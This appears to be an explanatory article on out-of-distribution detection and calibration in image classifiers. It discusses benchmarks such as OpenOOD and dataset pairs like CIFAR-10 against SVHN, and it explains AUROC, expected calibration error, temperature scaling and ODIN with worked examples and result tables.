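On CIFAR-10 against STL-10, a perfect dataset-change detector has an AUROC of 1. A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 must reach at least 0.89 on the nine shared classes, even if it finds every monkey. The pair therefore tests dataset-change detection. For detecting new classes, a high AUROC is a warning sign and the ideal is 0.55, which a detector gets by finding every monkey and performing at chance on the shared classes.

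Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) take the new-class view in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark for OOD detection. They argue that a detector shouldn't flag a blurry dog, because it is still a dog. Their formal definition, however, calls a distribution OOD if nearly all of it lies where in-distribution data almost never occur. Taken literally, this would include blurry dogs if the training data contained only sharp ones. In the benchmark itself, they count a dataset as OOD only if its classes are new.

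Zhang and colleagues measured how often detectors reject known classes that look different, using a classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. In this "full-spectrum" test, they added corrupted images, images in other styles such as drawings, and newly collected photographs of the same classes to the ID test set. The AUROC of maximum softmax probability fell from 76.02 to 60.79 on OOD sets that resemble ImageNet, and from 85.23 to 72.32 on less similar ones. Most other detectors also lost more than ten points on the similar sets.

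Zhang and colleagues regard this sensitivity as a fault, because a system that rejects such images withholds answers it could have given. But the classifier's accuracy on the ID test set fell from 76% to 54%, so it got many of the added images wrong. Flagging those would have been useful. Someone who has just replaced a camera may want a warning even if the objects haven't changed. Tajwar and colleagues cite work by Ruff and colleagues (2020) that treats unseen corruptions of known classes as the anomalies worth finding. AUROC can't settle this disagreement because it ignores class labels.

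Tajwar and colleagues tested a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 and STL-10 as separate OOD sets. These sets show nearly the same objects but come from different collections, so comparing them gives an idea of how much the change of source contributes. The AUROC of maximum softmax probability was 78.1 for CIFAR-10 and 79.4 for STL-10, and that of the Mahalanobis distance was 75.3 and 77.6. The change from Tiny Images to shrunken ImageNet photographs therefore added only one or two points, at least for these scores and this classifier.

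Shrinking images can also leave artefacts that a detector picks up. Zhang and colleagues exclude resized versions of Tiny ImageNet (a 200-class subset of ImageNet) and LSUN (a dataset of scenes), both popular OOD sets, because visible resizing artefacts make them too easy to detect. STL-10 images need shrinking too, so results for this pair may depend partly on the resizing method.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD

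Benchmarks often sort OOD sets by their similarity to the training data. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, describes near-OOD sets as having similar but unseen classes and far-OOD sets as differing substantially in content or domain. The same dataset can be near-OOD for one training set and far-OOD for another. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, CIFAR-10 is near-OOD for a CIFAR-100 classifier and far-OOD for an MNIST classifier.

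For CIFAR-10, OpenOOD v1.5 sorts datasets into near-OOD and far-OOD by what the images show. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are near-OOD because they contain specific objects, as CIFAR-10 does. MNIST, SVHN, Textures (close-up patterns) and Places365 (scenes) are far-OOD. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because their content overlaps with CIFAR. The same rule would remove every STL-10 class except monkeys, because the others overlap with CIFAR-10.

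ImageNet has so many classes that similarity is hard to judge, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its OOD sets by how poorly detectors performed on them. The near-OOD sets are therefore harder by definition, and we can't use the gap between the groups to tell whether similarity causes the difficulty.

The CIFAR groups don't have this problem, but their far-OOD sets aren't always easier to detect than their near-OOD sets. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, maximum softmax probability has an average AUROC of 80.27 on the near-OOD sets and 77.76 on the far-OOD sets. Tajwar and colleagues found another exception with CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Faces look very different from the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, yet maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of only 74.3 on this pair, twelve points lower than with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set.

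### Which CIFAR-10 pairs are close to saturated?

Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, list OpenOOD v1.5 results for each CIFAR-10 pair, together with results for their own detector, FOLD. FOLD measures how sharply the energy score curves as an image's features change. ViM, another detector in the list, combines the logits with the part of an image's features that lies outside the main directions of the training data. All these detectors use the same kind of network, a small ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, and the figures are AUROC averages over three training runs:

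| Detection score | CIFAR-100 (near) | Tiny ImageNet (near) | MNIST (far) | SVHN (far) | Textures (far) | Places365 (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 87.19 | 88.87 | 92.63 | 91.46 | 89.89 | 88.92 |
| Energy | 86.36 | 88.80 | 94.32 | 91.79 | 89.47 | 89.25 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 83.59 | 84.81 | 90.10 | 91.18 | 92.69 | 84.90 |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.73 | 91.56 | 94.26 | 92.67 | 93.16 | 91.77 |
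| ViM | 87.75 | 89.62 | 94.76 | 94.50 | 95.15 | 89.49 |
| FOLD | 89.45 | 91.83 | 94.66 | 91.56 | 93.80 | 93.46 |

The best AUROC is about 95 on MNIST, Textures and SVHN, higher than on the other datasets. It is lowest on CIFAR-100, where none of the detectors that Park and colleagues tested reached 90. Even an AUROC of 95 leaves many errors. When ViM is set to catch 95% of SVHN images, it also flags 19% of the CIFAR-10 test images. When the nearest-neighbour score is set to catch 95% of CIFAR-100 images, it flags 38% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

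Recent detectors that leave the network unchanged have hardly improved on older ones here. FOLD and the nearest-neighbour score, which dates from 2022, both average 90.64 on the two near-OOD sets. On the four far-OOD sets, FOLD averages 93.37 and ViM, also from 2022, 93.48. FOLD's advantage is that it performs about equally well on CIFAR and ImageNet and takes little more computation than running the classifier. Methods that change the training score higher. According to *RankOOD*, the best far-OOD average for CIFAR-10 is 96.74, from LogitNorm, and the best near-OOD average is 94.82, from Outlier Exposure, which trains on additional out-of-distribution images. Zhang and colleagues warn that Outlier Exposure helps mainly when these images resemble the ones in the test.

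Tuning partly explains why some older papers report AUROCs of 98 or 99 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, which make the pair look solved. Tajwar and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis detector scored 95.1 on this pair when they chose its settings without any OOD images, and 98.2 when they used SVHN images to choose them. OpenOOD v1.5 avoids this problem by tuning detectors on separate images from classes that don't occur in the OOD test sets. The lower figure is a better guide to how a system will perform in use, because its developers don't know which OOD inputs it will receive.

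### Why no detector wins on every pair

Tajwar and colleagues tested whether any popular detector is better than the others across many dataset pairs. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and drew the OOD sets from seven datasets: the same three, STL-10, CelebA, and the resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN. They excluded pairs of a dataset with itself and two pairs with overlapping classes, which left 16 pairs.

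They compared maximum softmax probability, ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance, without using OOD images for tuning. In this setting, ODIN amounts to maximum softmax probability at a temperature of 1,000. They then repeated the experiment with only a tenth of the training images. These are their AUROC values for six of the pairs:

| Dataset pair | Softmax, all data | ODIN, all data | Mahalanobis, all data | Softmax, 10% | ODIN, 10% | Mahalanobis, 10% |
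|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 95.0 | 95.7 | 95.1 | 60.5 | 55.5 | 89.7 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 89.7 | 77.8 | 79.0 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 74.3 | 67.6 | 76.0 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 65.9 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 80.7 | 81.2 | 88.1 | 55.8 | 52.8 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 78.1 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 55.3 |
| CIFAR-100 against STL-10 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 77.6 | 62.0 | 62.5 | 54.9 |

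None of the three detectors was best on every pair. The Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs with all the training data, but on only 3 with a tenth of it. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this reversal to the covariance matrix, which takes many images to estimate well.

Counting wins exaggerates the reversal, however. Seven of the Mahalanobis detector's twelve wins with full data were by less than one point, a difference that a new training seed can cause. With a tenth of the data, two of its three remaining wins were by about 30 points or more, both with SVHN as the OOD set. Averaged over all 16 pairs, the Mahalanobis detector scores 89.9 to ODIN's 88.5 with full data, and 77.6 to 77.8 with a tenth of it. Six of the pairs also use the resized datasets that Zhang and colleagues reject. The most reliable result is that the ranking depends on the pair. With little training data,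 the Mahalanobis detector is far better at detecting SVHN and clearly worse at detecting CIFAR-100.

Tajwar and colleagues also built two two-dimensional examples to show why this happens. In the first, the two familiar classes form clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the foreign points lie around (6.5, 6.5). The classifier's boundary runs roughly halfway between the clusters. The foreign points are about three times as far from it as the familiar ones, so the classifier is more confident about the foreign points. Maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 0%, and the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 100%.

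In the second example, the foreign points lie close to the boundary, and a few stray points from one of the familiar classes lie next to them. Maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 100%, because confidence is low near the boundary. The distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of only 32.5%, because the foreign points are so close to the stray ones. Averaging the distance to all the training points in each class and taking the smallest average raises this to 100%.

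Both classifiers are perfectly accurate on familiar points in both examples, so accuracy doesn't indicate which detector will fail. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that none of about 40 methods was consistently best on CIFAR and ImageNet. Tajwar and colleagues suggest studying narrower problems, in which the foreign inputs have something in common, instead of looking for a detector that works on any pair.

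### When SVHN looks more familiar than CIFAR-10

The best-known case of a detector ranking CIFAR-10 and SVHN the wrong way round involves generative models, which learn a probability density over images rather than learning to assign labels. The density a model gives an image is called the image's likelihood, and a natural way to detect out-of-distribution images is to flag those with low likelihood.

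In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) trained generative models on CIFAR-10 and found that the models gave SVHN images higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 test images. A detector based on this likelihood ranks most pairs of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images in the wrong order, so its AUROC is below 0.5. Models trained on SVHN, however, gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than SVHN images.

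Nalisnick and colleagues explain this partly by the pixel values. The two datasets have similar averages, but SVHN images vary less, so they lie inside the range that CIFAR-10 covers. A simplified model shows how strong this effect can be. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that in familiar images each number independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the model has learnt this distribution perfectly. The logarithm of an image's likelihood is then

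log p(x) = constant − ½ · Σ_i x_i²

The sum of squares is about 3,072 for familiar images and about 768 for foreign images with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the foreign images' log-likelihood is higher by about 1,150. Log-likelihood varies by only about 40 among familiar images, so nearly every foreign image gets a higher likelihood than every familiar one, and AUROC is close to 0. This happens even though the model is correct, because familiar images are spread over so many possibilities that each has a low density, although together they make up nearly all the probability.

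Bitterwolf and colleagues give a more general reason why likelihood is a poor detection score. They prove that likelihood ranks images in the same order as an ideal classifier trained to distinguish the training images from uniform random noise. House numbers look nothing like random noise, so there is no reason to expect such a classifier to rank them as out-of-distribution.

An AUROC close to 0 still means that the two groups are well separated, but to choose whether high or low likelihood should count as foreign, you would need to know in advance which kind of foreign image to expect. In the simplified model, reversing the score so that high likelihood counts as foreign would give an AUROC close to 1 for the foreign images above, but would lower it from nearly 1 to nearly 0 for foreign images with a standard deviation of 2.

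## How is calibration measured, and what can it mean for foreign inputs?

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among the images that get a confidence of 0.8, for example, it should name the correct class for 80%. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

P(ŷ = y | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

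where ŷ is the predicted class and y the correct one. This is a statement about groups of images, because a single prediction is simply right or wrong. It also depends on which images are in the group, so a classifier can be calibrated on the CIFAR-10 test set and badly calibrated on blurred copies of the same images.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Few images in a test set have exactly the same confidence, so researchers group predictions into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence. The points of a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal, and those of an overconfident one lie below it. The diagram doesn't show how many images are in each bin, so a large gap between accuracy and confidence may involve only a handful of images.

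Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the number of images in each bin:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here |B_m| is the number of images in bin m, n is the total, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. Suppose a classifier produces these results on 100 images:

| Confidence range | Images | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
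|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.04 |

ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.07. The classifier is underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the other two. With all 100 images in one bin, the mean confidence is 0.85, the accuracy is 0.82 and ECE falls to 0.03, because the opposite errors partly cancel. No choice of bins can make ECE smaller than this difference between mean confidence and accuracy.

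*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) also reports a signed ECE, which leaves out the absolute value. In the example it is −0.03, and the minus sign indicates overconfidence. Its value doesn't depend on the choice of bins, but it can be zero for a classifier that is overconfident on some images and underconfident on others.

ECE can miss errors when bins are wide, and noise inflates it when bins are so narrow that each holds few images. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives every image a confidence close to 0.8. With ten images per bin, the accuracy of a bin differs from 0.8 by about 0.10 on average by chance, so ECE is about 0.10 when it should be 0. With 1,000 images per bin, it is about 0.01. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) shows that this upward bias is smaller for more accurate classifiers.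 In one of its comparisons, the number of bins determined whether more accurate networks had higher or lower ECE than less accurate ones.

Papers also place the bins differently. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, and Minderer and colleagues use 100 bins with equal numbers of images. *AugMix* (2019) uses bins of 100 predictions and averages the squared gaps before taking the square root. ECE values from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the bins match.

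### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss need no bins. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Averaged over n images, they are

Brier = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_k (p_ik − y_ik)²

Log loss = −(1/n) Σ_i log p_i(correct class)

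Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. ECE is not one, as a comparison of three classifiers on ten equally common classes shows. The two accurate classifiers spread their remaining probability evenly over the other nine classes:

| Classifier | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every class 0.1 on every image | 0 | 0.900 | 2.30 |
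| 95% accurate, confidence always 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.099 | 0.35 |
| 95% accurate, confidence always 0.95 | 0 | 0.097 | 0.31 |

The first classifier has learnt nothing, but its ECE is perfect because it is right 10% of the time with a confidence of 0.1. The Brier score and log loss do show that it performs poorly, but they combine calibration with accuracy, and the Brier score hardly distinguishes the overconfident classifier from the calibrated one.

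A simpler Brier score, which looks only at confidence and whether the prediction was right, splits into two parts:

average of (confidence − correct)² = average of (a − confidence)² + average of a · (1 − a)

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and a is the accuracy among images with the same confidence. The first part measures calibration. The second, called refinement, is small when the images at each confidence level are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. If every image in the 100-image example has its bin's mean confidence, calibration contributes 0.006 and refinement 0.133, so refinement makes up about 96% of the score.

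Another weakness of log loss is that a few images can dominate it. If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9, about the same as the total for 66 images on which it gives the correct class 0.9. Minderer and colleagues found that both scores closely follow classification error across models, so they subtracted the part that error predicts before using the scores to compare calibration.

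### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling repairs calibration after training by adjusting the softmax temperature T. Guo and colleagues choose the T that minimises log loss on labelled validation images, 5,000 of them for CIFAR, and leave the rest of the network unchanged. Accuracy stays the same. These are some of their ECE values, in percent:

| Dataset | Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
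| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.6 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53 | 1.26 |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48 | 1.86 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to continued training after a network already classifies almost all its training images correctly. The network can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. In one run on CIFAR-100, test error fell from 29% to 27% while log loss on the test set got worse.

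Surprisingly, a single number, T, corrects much of the error. When Guo and colleagues fitted a separate factor for each class, the factors were nearly equal, which suggests that these networks were overconfident to a similar degree on every class. But they fitted T on images from the same source as the training data, so the procedure doesn't constrain confidence on foreign inputs such as images of house numbers.

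### Three properties that go by the name of calibration

Papers on uncertainty use "calibration" for at least three properties:

| Property | What it requires | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | 80% of predictions made with confidence 0.8 are right | ECE |
| Ranking of errors | wrong predictions get lower confidence than right ones | correctness AUROC |
| Calibrated OOD probability | 80% of inputs given an OOD probability of 0.8 are foreign | ECE, with "foreign" in place of "correct" |

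Correctness AUROC is the probability that a classifier's confidence is lower on a randomly drawn wrong prediction than on a randomly drawn right one. Relative area under the lift curve (rAULC) also evaluates how well confidence ranks right predictions above wrong ones. With maximum softmax probability as the confidence score, *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (2020) reports a correctness AUROC of 93.3 on CIFAR-10 and 86.8 on CIFAR-100, close to Hendrycks and Gimpel's figures.

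A classifier's confidence can rank right predictions above wrong ones without being well calibrated, and it can become better calibrated without ranking them any better. In the 100-image example, correctness AUROC is 0.70 if every image has its bin's mean confidence. Replacing these confidences with the bins' accuracies of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.94 lowers ECE from 0.07 to 0, but correctness AUROC stays at 0.70. If the classifier instead gave 0.9 to all 82 right predictions and 0.8 to all 18 wrong ones, correctness AUROC would be a perfect 1 and ECE would be 0.23.

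Calibrated OOD detection requires converting the detection score into a probability, and the result depends on how common foreign inputs are. Suppose a detector is calibrated on a test set that is half foreign, and it gives an image an OOD probability of 0.5. Images with that score are equally common among the foreign and in-distribution images. If only one input in 1,000 is foreign, the correct probability for the same image is 0.001.

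### When no answer is right

Every answer a CIFAR-10 classifier can give for a house number in SVHN is wrong, so its accuracy there is 0 and its ECE on SVHN alone equals its mean confidence. Confidence is the largest class probability, which is never below 0.1 with ten classes, so even a network that spreads its probability evenly has an ECE of 0.1. A classifier with 100 classes can have an ECE as low as 0.01, but only because it has more classes.

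You could also argue that accuracy has no meaning here, because SVHN images have no correct label among the CIFAR-10 classes. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) take this view in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, where they report the distributions of confidence and entropy on SVHN but don't calculate ECE.

ECE has a similar problem when people disagree about the correct label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, used sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled. An ideal classifier, whose probabilities matched the share of votes for each label, had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary language model. The ideal classifier always picked the majority label, so its accuracy was 1, but its confidence was lower wherever people disagreed. In both cases, ECE is calculated as if each input had exactly one correct answer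 on the list.

### How papers treat foreign inputs

Some papers set uniform probabilities as the target for foreign inputs. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) argues that calibration should cover these inputs too, and trains the network to give every class equal probability on a set of outliers. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) defines calibration as confidence that matches accuracy on familiar inputs, and as high uncertainty on foreign ones.

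The same target can be used after training. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) add unrelated images of textures to the validation set before fitting the temperature, and label each one with a probability of 1/K for every class. They also test a method whose target is zero for every class. Softmax probabilities can't all be zero, and the closest they can get in squared distance is again 1/K each.

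A uniform output is a sensible way to express ignorance, but it isn't calibrated on SVHN, where its confidence is 0.1 and its accuracy is 0. It is also the wrong target for images that look unfamiliar but show known classes. For example, most STL-10 images show CIFAR-10 classes, and a network that classifies them correctly should be confident about them.

Other papers leave foreign inputs out of the calibration measurement. *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) presents a detection method but calculates ECE only on the ID test set, so its ECE values do not reflect the model's confidence on the foreign images used to test detection.

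The most common way to test calibration beyond the ID test set is with images that look different but keep their labels, so that accuracy and ECE still have their usual meaning. CIFAR-10-C, for example, consists of CIFAR-10 test images with noise, blur, weather effects or digital artefacts at five levels of severity. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration* that detection research concentrates on new classes, while calibration research concentrates on changes in appearance. A paper that reports AUROC on SVHN and ECE on CIFAR-10-C has measured the two properties on different images, so a difference between the two results may come from the images.

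### What happens if you pool the two test sets

Counting every answer on a foreign image as wrong makes it possible to calculate one ECE for a whole dataset pair. Suppose a classifier has an accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.95 on 10,000 ID images, and a mean confidence of 0.60 on 10,000 SVHN images. Over all 20,000 images:

mean confidence = (0.95 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.775

accuracy = (0.95 + 0) / 2 = 0.475

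The difference is 0.30, so pooled ECE is at least 0.30, however well the detector separates the two sets. If the classifier is calibrated on the ID images at every level of confidence, pooled ECE is exactly 0.30, because the ID images add nothing to the gap in any bin and each SVHN image adds its full confidence.

Detection can be perfect or worse than guessing at the same pooled ECE of 0.30. If every ID image has a confidence of 0.95 and every SVHN image has 0.60, AUROC is 1. If instead five ninths of the SVHN images have a confidence of 1 and the rest have 0.1, their mean confidence is still 0.60 and pooled ECE doesn't change, but AUROC falls to 0.44.

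Pooled ECE also depends on the share of images that come from SVHN. If that share were one in 1,000, the same classifier could have a pooled ECE of 0.0006. A low pooled ECE can also be misleading. A classifier that gave all 20,000 images a confidence of 0.475 would have a pooled ECE of 0, but it would be useless for detection and badly underconfident on the ID images, where it is right 95% of the time.

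### Calibration on increasingly corrupted images

Ovadia and colleagues ran the best-known early test of calibration under shift. They trained 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including an ensemble of ten networks, and tested them on 80 corrupted versions of the test set (16 types of corruption at five intensities). The table shows the quartiles of ECE over these 80 versions, so for a quarter of them ECE was at least as high as the last column:

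| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling did well under mild corruption, but its ECE rose steeply as the corruption got worse. The ensemble was slightly worse than temperature scaling at the lower quartile and clearly better at the upper one. Most of the ensemble's benefit came from the first five networks. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under moderate or strong corruption, so the ensemble's size alone doesn't explain its advantage.

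Dropout had a slightly lower median ECE than the ensemble, but its median Brier score was worse, at 0.349 against 0.299. The ensemble was also more accurate on corrupted images, which improves its Brier score. On ImageNet, the ensemble had the lowest median ECE, at 0.032 compared with 0.072 for temperature scaling. On a dataset of advertising clicks, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

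Ovadia and colleagues concluded that good calibration on the ordinary test set doesn't usually carry over to shifted data. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 ImageNet models and found that it often does when comparing architectures. The models that best combined accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also did so on newly collected photographs, artistic renditions and deliberately difficult images. The two results are compatible because Ovadia and colleagues mostly compared methods applied to the same architecture. Calibration still got worse under corruption, but more slowly for vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, two newer non-convolutional designs.

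Some newer models are underconfident before any shift, so shift can lower their ECE. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports an ECE of 0.094 for ConvNeXt on ImageNet and 0.038 for an older vision transformer, although ConvNeXt was more accurate. On newly collected ImageNet photographs, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. Shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, so it can cancel underconfidence. For example, if a model's confidence falls from 0.77 to 0.71 and its accuracy from 0.86 to 0.71, the gap disappears even though accuracy fell by 0.15 and confidence by only 0.06.

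Temperature scaling removes this accidental margin. It reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet to 0.016, but for another new model, EVA, it raised ECE by 0.034 at the strongest level of corruption. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests models for satellite images, temperature scaling barely changed ECE under heavy simulated cloud (0.400 before, 0.403 after). *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports ECE above 0.55 for uncorrected classifiers on sketches of ImageNet classes, which its method often reduces to below 0.15.

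Ensembles have performed fairly well, with exceptions. Seligmann and colleagues tested them on shifts that occur in practice, such as wildlife photographs from new camera locations. Ensembles nearly always reduced overconfidence, but they tended to be underconfident when the single models were already well calibrated. Ensembling brought almost no benefit for fine-tuned language models, perhaps because all members started from the same pretrained network and ended up too similar.

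Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models for eight tasks, on images ranging from wildlife photographs to mammograms. Adding texture images when fitting the temperature improved calibration on shifted images of known classes, even though textures are unrelated to mammograms. On several tasks, however, it worsened calibration on familiar images, probably because the textures raise the temperature, which lowers confidence on every image. For ensembles, adding textures often worsened calibration on both kinds of images, presumably because averaging the models' predictions had already lowered confidence.

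## Why does good detection not imply good calibration?

AUROC depends only on the order of the detection scores, while calibration depends on the values of the confidences. One can therefore change without the other, even with maximum softmax probability, where the same number is both the detection score and the confidence. With energy or Mahalanobis distance, detection and calibration are even less closely linked, because you can replace the detector without changing the confidences.

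### Changing the values but not the order

Take a classifier that is calibrated on its ID test set and right on 90% of the images, so its mean confidence is 0.90. Now replace every confidence c, on ID and OOD images alike, by

c′ = 0.99 + 0.01c

A confidence of 0.60 becomes 0.996, and one of 0.95 becomes 0.9995. The order stays the same, so AUROC does too. Images that had a confidence of c are still right with frequency c, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is now

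c′ − c = 0.99 · (1 − c)

The average gap is 0.99 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.099, so ECE rises from 0 to 0.099. The choice of bins doesn't affect this, because the classifier is now overconfident at every confidence level. A classifier that gave every image a confidence of 1 would have an only slightly higher ECE of 0.10.

Good calibration does not imply good detection either. Suppose the classifier is 90% accurate on the ID test set and gives every image, ID or OOD, a confidence of 0.90. Its ECE on the ID test set is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 because all the images tie.

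A constant confidence is artificial, but a realistic calibrated classifier isn't guaranteed to detect OOD images well either. Suppose its ID confidences range from 0.50 to 0.99 and match its accuracy at every level. AUROC is 1 if it gives every OOD image a confidence of 0.30, and 0 if it gives every OOD image 0.999. ECE on the ID test set is 0 in both cases because it doesn't include the OOD images.

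### Why a temperature can change the order

Dividing the logits by a temperature changes all the confidences. Whether it changes their order depends on the number of classes. With two classes, confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)), where d is the difference between the two logits. The image with the larger d has the higher confidence at every temperature, so the order can't change.

With three or more classes it can, as these two images show:

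| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | At T = 10 | At T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, −10 | 0.731 | 0.459 | 0.3349 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.787 | 0.379 | 0.3338 |

At T = 1, the closest rival class matters most. The largest logit leads its closest rival by 1 in the first image and by 2 in the second, so the second image gets the higher confidence. At high temperatures, the distant classes count as much as the close ones. For K classes and a large T,

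confidence ≈ 1/K + (z_max − z̄) / (K · T)

where z_max is the largest logit and z̄ the average of all K. The difference z_max − z̄ is 4.67 for the first image and 1.33 for the second, so the first image now comes out ahead. The order of this pair already reverses at a temperature of about 1.44.

If a system outputs only one probability per example, temperature scaling can't change how the examples are ranked, and AUROC depends only on that ranking. In *VERDICT*, Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) studied a system that extracts fields such as names and dates from scanned documents and estimates the probability that each one is right. They fitted one temperature on 100 labelled fields from an unfamiliar kind of document. ECE fell by 0.004 to 0.159 across all eight out-of-distribution settings, but remained between 0.069 and 0.354. AUROC was exactly the same in 399 of 400 results. Their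 AUROC measures how well the probabilities separate right fields from wrong ones, not unfamiliar documents from familiar ones, but temperature scaling preserves the ranking in both cases.

### ODIN: a temperature chosen for detection

The ODIN detector takes advantage of the reordering. It scores an image in three steps:

1. Compute the softmax probabilities at a temperature T of up to 1,000.
2. Shift every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the confidence: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log p_max(x; T)).
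3. Run the shifted image through the network and use its confidence at temperature T as the detection score, where a low value means a foreign image.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* explains the benefit of a high temperature with an approximation. When T is large, confidence rises with

U_1 − U_2 / (2T)

where U_1 is the average gap between the largest logit and each of the others, and U_2 is the average squared gap. Familiar images tend to have a larger U_1, which raises their confidence and helps detection. But among images with the same U_1, the familiar ones tend to have a larger U_2, which lowers it again. A likely reason is that known classes resemble each other unevenly. For a photograph of a dog, the logit for "cat" is close to the one for "dog", and the logit for "truck" is far below both. A foreign image in the paper had one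 large logit, and the others were close together.

The logits 3, 2 and −10 in the table have the dog's pattern. They give U_1 = 7 and U_2 = 85, compared with 2 and 4 for the other image. A high temperature makes the U_2 term negligible. Raising the temperature above about 100 hardly improves detection further.

The pixel shift raises the logarithm of the confidence by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients over all pixels. This sum tended to be larger for CIFAR-10 images than for images from other datasets, so the shift raises the log confidence of CIFAR-10 images more and widens the gap between the two groups.

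ODIN's reported gains over maximum softmax probability were large for their time. These are some of them, in percent, for two common types of image network:

| Dataset pair | Network | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, ODIN | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against cropped Tiny ImageNet | DenseNet | 95.3 | 99.1 | 34.7 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-10 against cropped Tiny ImageNet | Wide ResNet | 92.9 | 94.2 | 38.9 | 23.4 |
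| CIFAR-100 against cropped Tiny ImageNet | DenseNet | 83.0 | 97.1 | 67.8 | 17.3 |
| 80 CIFAR-100 classes against the other 20 | DenseNet | 76.6 | 77.8 | 84.1 | 81.1 |

The last row shows that ODIN helped little when both sets came from the same source and differed only in their classes. The experimenters also tuned T and ε for each OOD dataset, choosing the values that gave the lowest FPR95 on 1,000 of its images. They report that the choice of OOD images for tuning seemed not to matter. However, when Tajwar and colleagues tested ODIN without tuning it on OOD images, it scored slightly below plain softmax on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

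At a temperature of 1,000, ODIN's confidences are useless as probabilities. If the largest of ten logits exceeds each of the others by 10, the confidence is only 0.101. The DenseNet classified 95.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so with confidences this close to 0.10 its ECE would be about 0.85. Temperature scaling fits T to labelled ID images, and there is no reason to expect the same value from a search for the lowest FPR95.

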